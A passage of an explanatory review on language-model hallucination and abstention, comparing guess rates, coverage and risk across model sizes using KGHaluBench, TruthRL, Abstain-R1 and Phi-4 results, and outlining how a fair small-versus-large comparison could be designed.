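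A small model whose guess rate is low compared with Fable 5.1's would have a high rate compared with Carbon's, and larger models' guess rates can change within months. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut the guess rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Benchmark designers have begun to reward lower guess rates. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts accuracy and the avoidance of hallucination as separate components of the Intelligence Index.

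Microsoft made a similar tradeoff earlier with Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. The Phi-4 technical report (December 2024) describes training that made the model decline many more SimpleQA questions, most of which it would have got wrong. Its F-score on SimpleQA fell, but the developers considered the new behaviour better.

The formula for the F-score explains how this can happen. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions, which simplifies to

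2*T*/(1 + coverage).

If a model answers every question at first, the denominator of its F-score can at most halve. The score must therefore fall if the model loses more than half of its correct answers, no matter how many wrong answers it also drops. The invented small model loses only a fifth of its correct answers, and its F-score rises from 0.20 to 0.24.

### Models that know about the same amount

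Comparing two models with similar knowledge isolates the effect of guessing. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to write about 200 words on people, businesses, paintings and other subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each response had to include three specific details, such as a person's birthplace. A program set aside the abstentions and compared each remaining response with a description of its subject. Responses that differed too much counted as hallucinations, and the rest counted as "aligned". The aligned responses were then checked for the three details.

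Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave aligned responses to 38.80% of the questions, and both got about 52% of the details in those responses wrong. They differed in what they did with the other questions:

| Model | Aligned | Hallucinated | Abstained | Hallucinated, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.80% | 30.00% | 31.20% | 43.64% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.80% | 58.67% | 2.53% | 60.21% |

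Llama gave as much correct information as Gemma with about half as many hallucinations. This is much better than refusing at random. Randomly withholding Gemma's responses until it answered as often as Llama would have left about 27% aligned and 41% hallucinated. Llama may be able to describe more subjects correctly than Gemma and have declined some of them, or it may simply be good at selecting which subjects to decline. Distinguishing these explanations would require making Llama answer the questions it refused.

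The benchmark's main accuracy score is misleading for this pair because an abstention earns one of the three available points. Llama scores 28.89% and Gemma 19.54%, but without that credit each would score between 18% and 19%. The automatic checks also make mistakes. The check for whether a response is aligned matched human graders' judgments 79% of the time.

How often the 25 models abstained had little to do with their size. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, declined less than 1%. Qwen2.5-72B declined 3% and hallucinated on 53% of all questions, while Llama-3.1-8B, a model one ninth its size, hallucinated on 30%. The larger model's rate of aligned responses was only 5 percentage points higher.

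Llama-3.1-405B declined 38% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B declined 31%, but only 11% of the larger model's attempts were hallucinations, compared with 44% of the smaller model's. The larger model also got 27% of the details wrong, compared with 52% for the smaller one. Since the two models declined similar shares of the questions, most of this difference must come from what the larger one knows and how well it chooses which questions to answer.

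### The same training at different sizes

Wei and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by running TruthRL on five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested each model on CRAG questions with retrieved documents. Each pair of numbers gives the percentages of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Model | Before training | After training | Coverage after | Risk before | Risk after |
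|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 / 45.1 | 48.9 / 21.5 | 70% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1 / 45.4 | 38.1 / 16.2 | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 / 38.4 | 50.4 / 17.3 | 68% | 44% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 / 43.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 | 76% | 47% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.2 / 27.1 | 58.2 / 18.2 | 76% | 33% | 24% |

Within the Qwen family, the results closely follow the invented example. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model's wrong-answer rate was 18 points higher than the 32-billion-parameter model's, and after training it was 2 points lower. The smaller model also gave fewer correct answers than the larger one, and that gap grew from 11 points to 20.

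Training a small model can sometimes replace using a larger one. After training, Llama-3.1-8B gave as many correct answers as the untrained Qwen2.5-32B, and its rate of wrong answers was 8 points lower. The advantage disappears if the larger model gets the same training. The trained 8- and 32-billion-parameter models happened to have almost the same coverage, with risks of 25.5% and 23.8%, respectively. The trained Qwen2.5-3B had a risk of 30% at 54% coverage. If the trained 32-billion-parameter model withheld more answers at random to match that coverage, its risk would still be 24%.

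Wei and colleagues point out that the smaller models improved more. Truthfulness rose by 22 to 32 points in the four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and by 11 points in the largest model. The smaller models had more wrong answers to remove, so their larger gains don't show that they became better at judging which questions they can answer correctly. Testing that would require a version of each model trained for accuracy alone, but Wei and colleagues report such versions only for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

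The documents also offset much of the larger model's advantage in knowledge, because when they contain the answer, a small model only has to find it. Before training, the share of correct answers ranged only from 45% to 56% across a tenfold range of model sizes. Without documents, the larger model's stored facts would probably give it a greater advantage, and the base-rate effect would probably be greater too.

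#### Equal risk at different coverage

Wei and colleagues also compared a trained 70-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, again with documents. These averages over CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue include the smaller models from the main experiments:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 37.6% | 14.6% | 52% | 28% |
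| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 63% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 50.7% | 28.6% | 79% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TruthRL | 50.9% | 21.0% | 72% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 28.3% | 93% | 30% |
| o3 | 66.7% | 32.7% | 99% | 33% |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-5 were wrong in about the same share of the answers they gave. The small model gave a third fewer wrong answers overall because it answered 63% of the questions, while GPT-5 answered 93%. If the extra questions GPT-5 answered were mostly harder ones, declining them would make its error rate much lower. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, about half of each model's answers were wrong, but GPT-5 answered 46% of all questions correctly and the small model answered 15% correctly.

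Wei and colleagues describe the trained 70-billion-parameter model as comparable to GPT-5. The two are comparable in risk and, on CRAG, in truthfulness, but the trained model's share of correct answers, averaged over the four datasets, was 14 percentage points lower. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models have since surpassed it.

### Abstaining without scale

The best evidence that a small model can learn to abstain as well as a much larger one comes from Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model. Liang and colleagues trained it on a mixture of answerable questions and questions that lacked necessary information, and published the work in Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics publication, in July 2026. The table compares Abstain-R1 with larger models on the researchers' own test set. The difference between a model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions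 shows how well it separates them, and refusing at random would give a difference of zero.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Difference | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | −9.4 | 48.8% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 47.7 | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 12.7% | 34.5 | 62.4% |
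| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | 8.5% | 25.3 | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.9% | 11.5% | 45.4 | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five examples in the prompt | 66.2% | 15.0% | 51.2 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 10.9% | 47.5 | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 8.5% | 43.7 | 78.6% |

Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Training brought it level with DeepSeek-V3, which is about 200 times its size. The trained model, Abstain-R1, also identified the missing information in 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 50.1% for DeepSeek-V3 and 46.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

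However, none of the larger models in the table had this training. With five worked examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5-32B was better than Abstain-R1 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, and it gave far more correct answers. The test also favours Abstain-R1 because the questions come largely from the same sources as the model's training data. On Abstain-QA, which the researchers didn't use in training, Abstain-R1 refused 40.1% of unanswerable questions, more than any other model. But it also refused 16.8% of answerable ones, a difference of 23 percentage points. The difference was 26 to 27 points for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which didn't have the abstention training.

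The model seems to have given up some correct answers in learning to abstain. It answered 57.2% of answerable questions correctly, about 10 points below the 67.5% that Liang and colleagues measured when they left unanswerable questions out of the training, though that version refused almost nothing. They argue that the model didn't give up correct answers, since its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. A penalty for refusing answerable questions limited the loss. When the researchers removed it, the model refused 36.2% of those questions instead of 20.4%, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%.

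In Abstain-R1, the clue that a question can't be answered is in the question's text, as it is in most of the questions that Nguyen and colleagues used to locate the commit-abstain circuit. The paper therefore can't establish that a 3-billion-parameter model would match DeepSeek-V3 at declining questions about obscure towns, where the clue has to come from the model's memory.

### The missing comparison

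The most useful experiment would give a small and a large model from the same family the same abstention training, test both on rare facts without documents, and compare their risks at the same coverage. TruthRL compared five model sizes but gave the models documents. KGHaluBench and AA-Omniscience test models as their developers released them, and Liang and colleagues trained only the small model.

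Matching coverage would not by itself show which model is better at abstaining. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and attempts a larger share *c* of the questions has a risk of at least

1 − *k*/*c*,

even if it picks perfectly. At the invented small model's coverage of 32%, that minimum is 37.5%, about the same as the large model's actual risk at 79.5% coverage. At 32% coverage, the large model could in principle make no mistakes at all. The larger model should therefore win almost any comparison at matched coverage, and the size of its lead tells a developer what the extra parameters are worth.

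To compare the quality of the refusals, an evaluator would place each model between its own random and perfect withholding lines. If a small model covered 60% of the distance from random to perfect and a large one covered 40%, the small model's refusals would match the limits of its knowledge more closely, even though its answers were less reliable. The baseline should be a version of each model trained only for accuracy, so that better answers aren't mistaken for better refusals. The evaluator would also need to ask both models every question several times before training, with no option to refuse, to estimate how many facts each can recall.

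A fair test should also include simple alternatives to training for the larger model, such as putting a few examples of abstention in its prompt, as was done with Qwen2.5-32B, or applying a confidence cutoff to its answers. Otherwise, the small model may score better because of training whose effect a developer could match in the larger model with a few lines of text.
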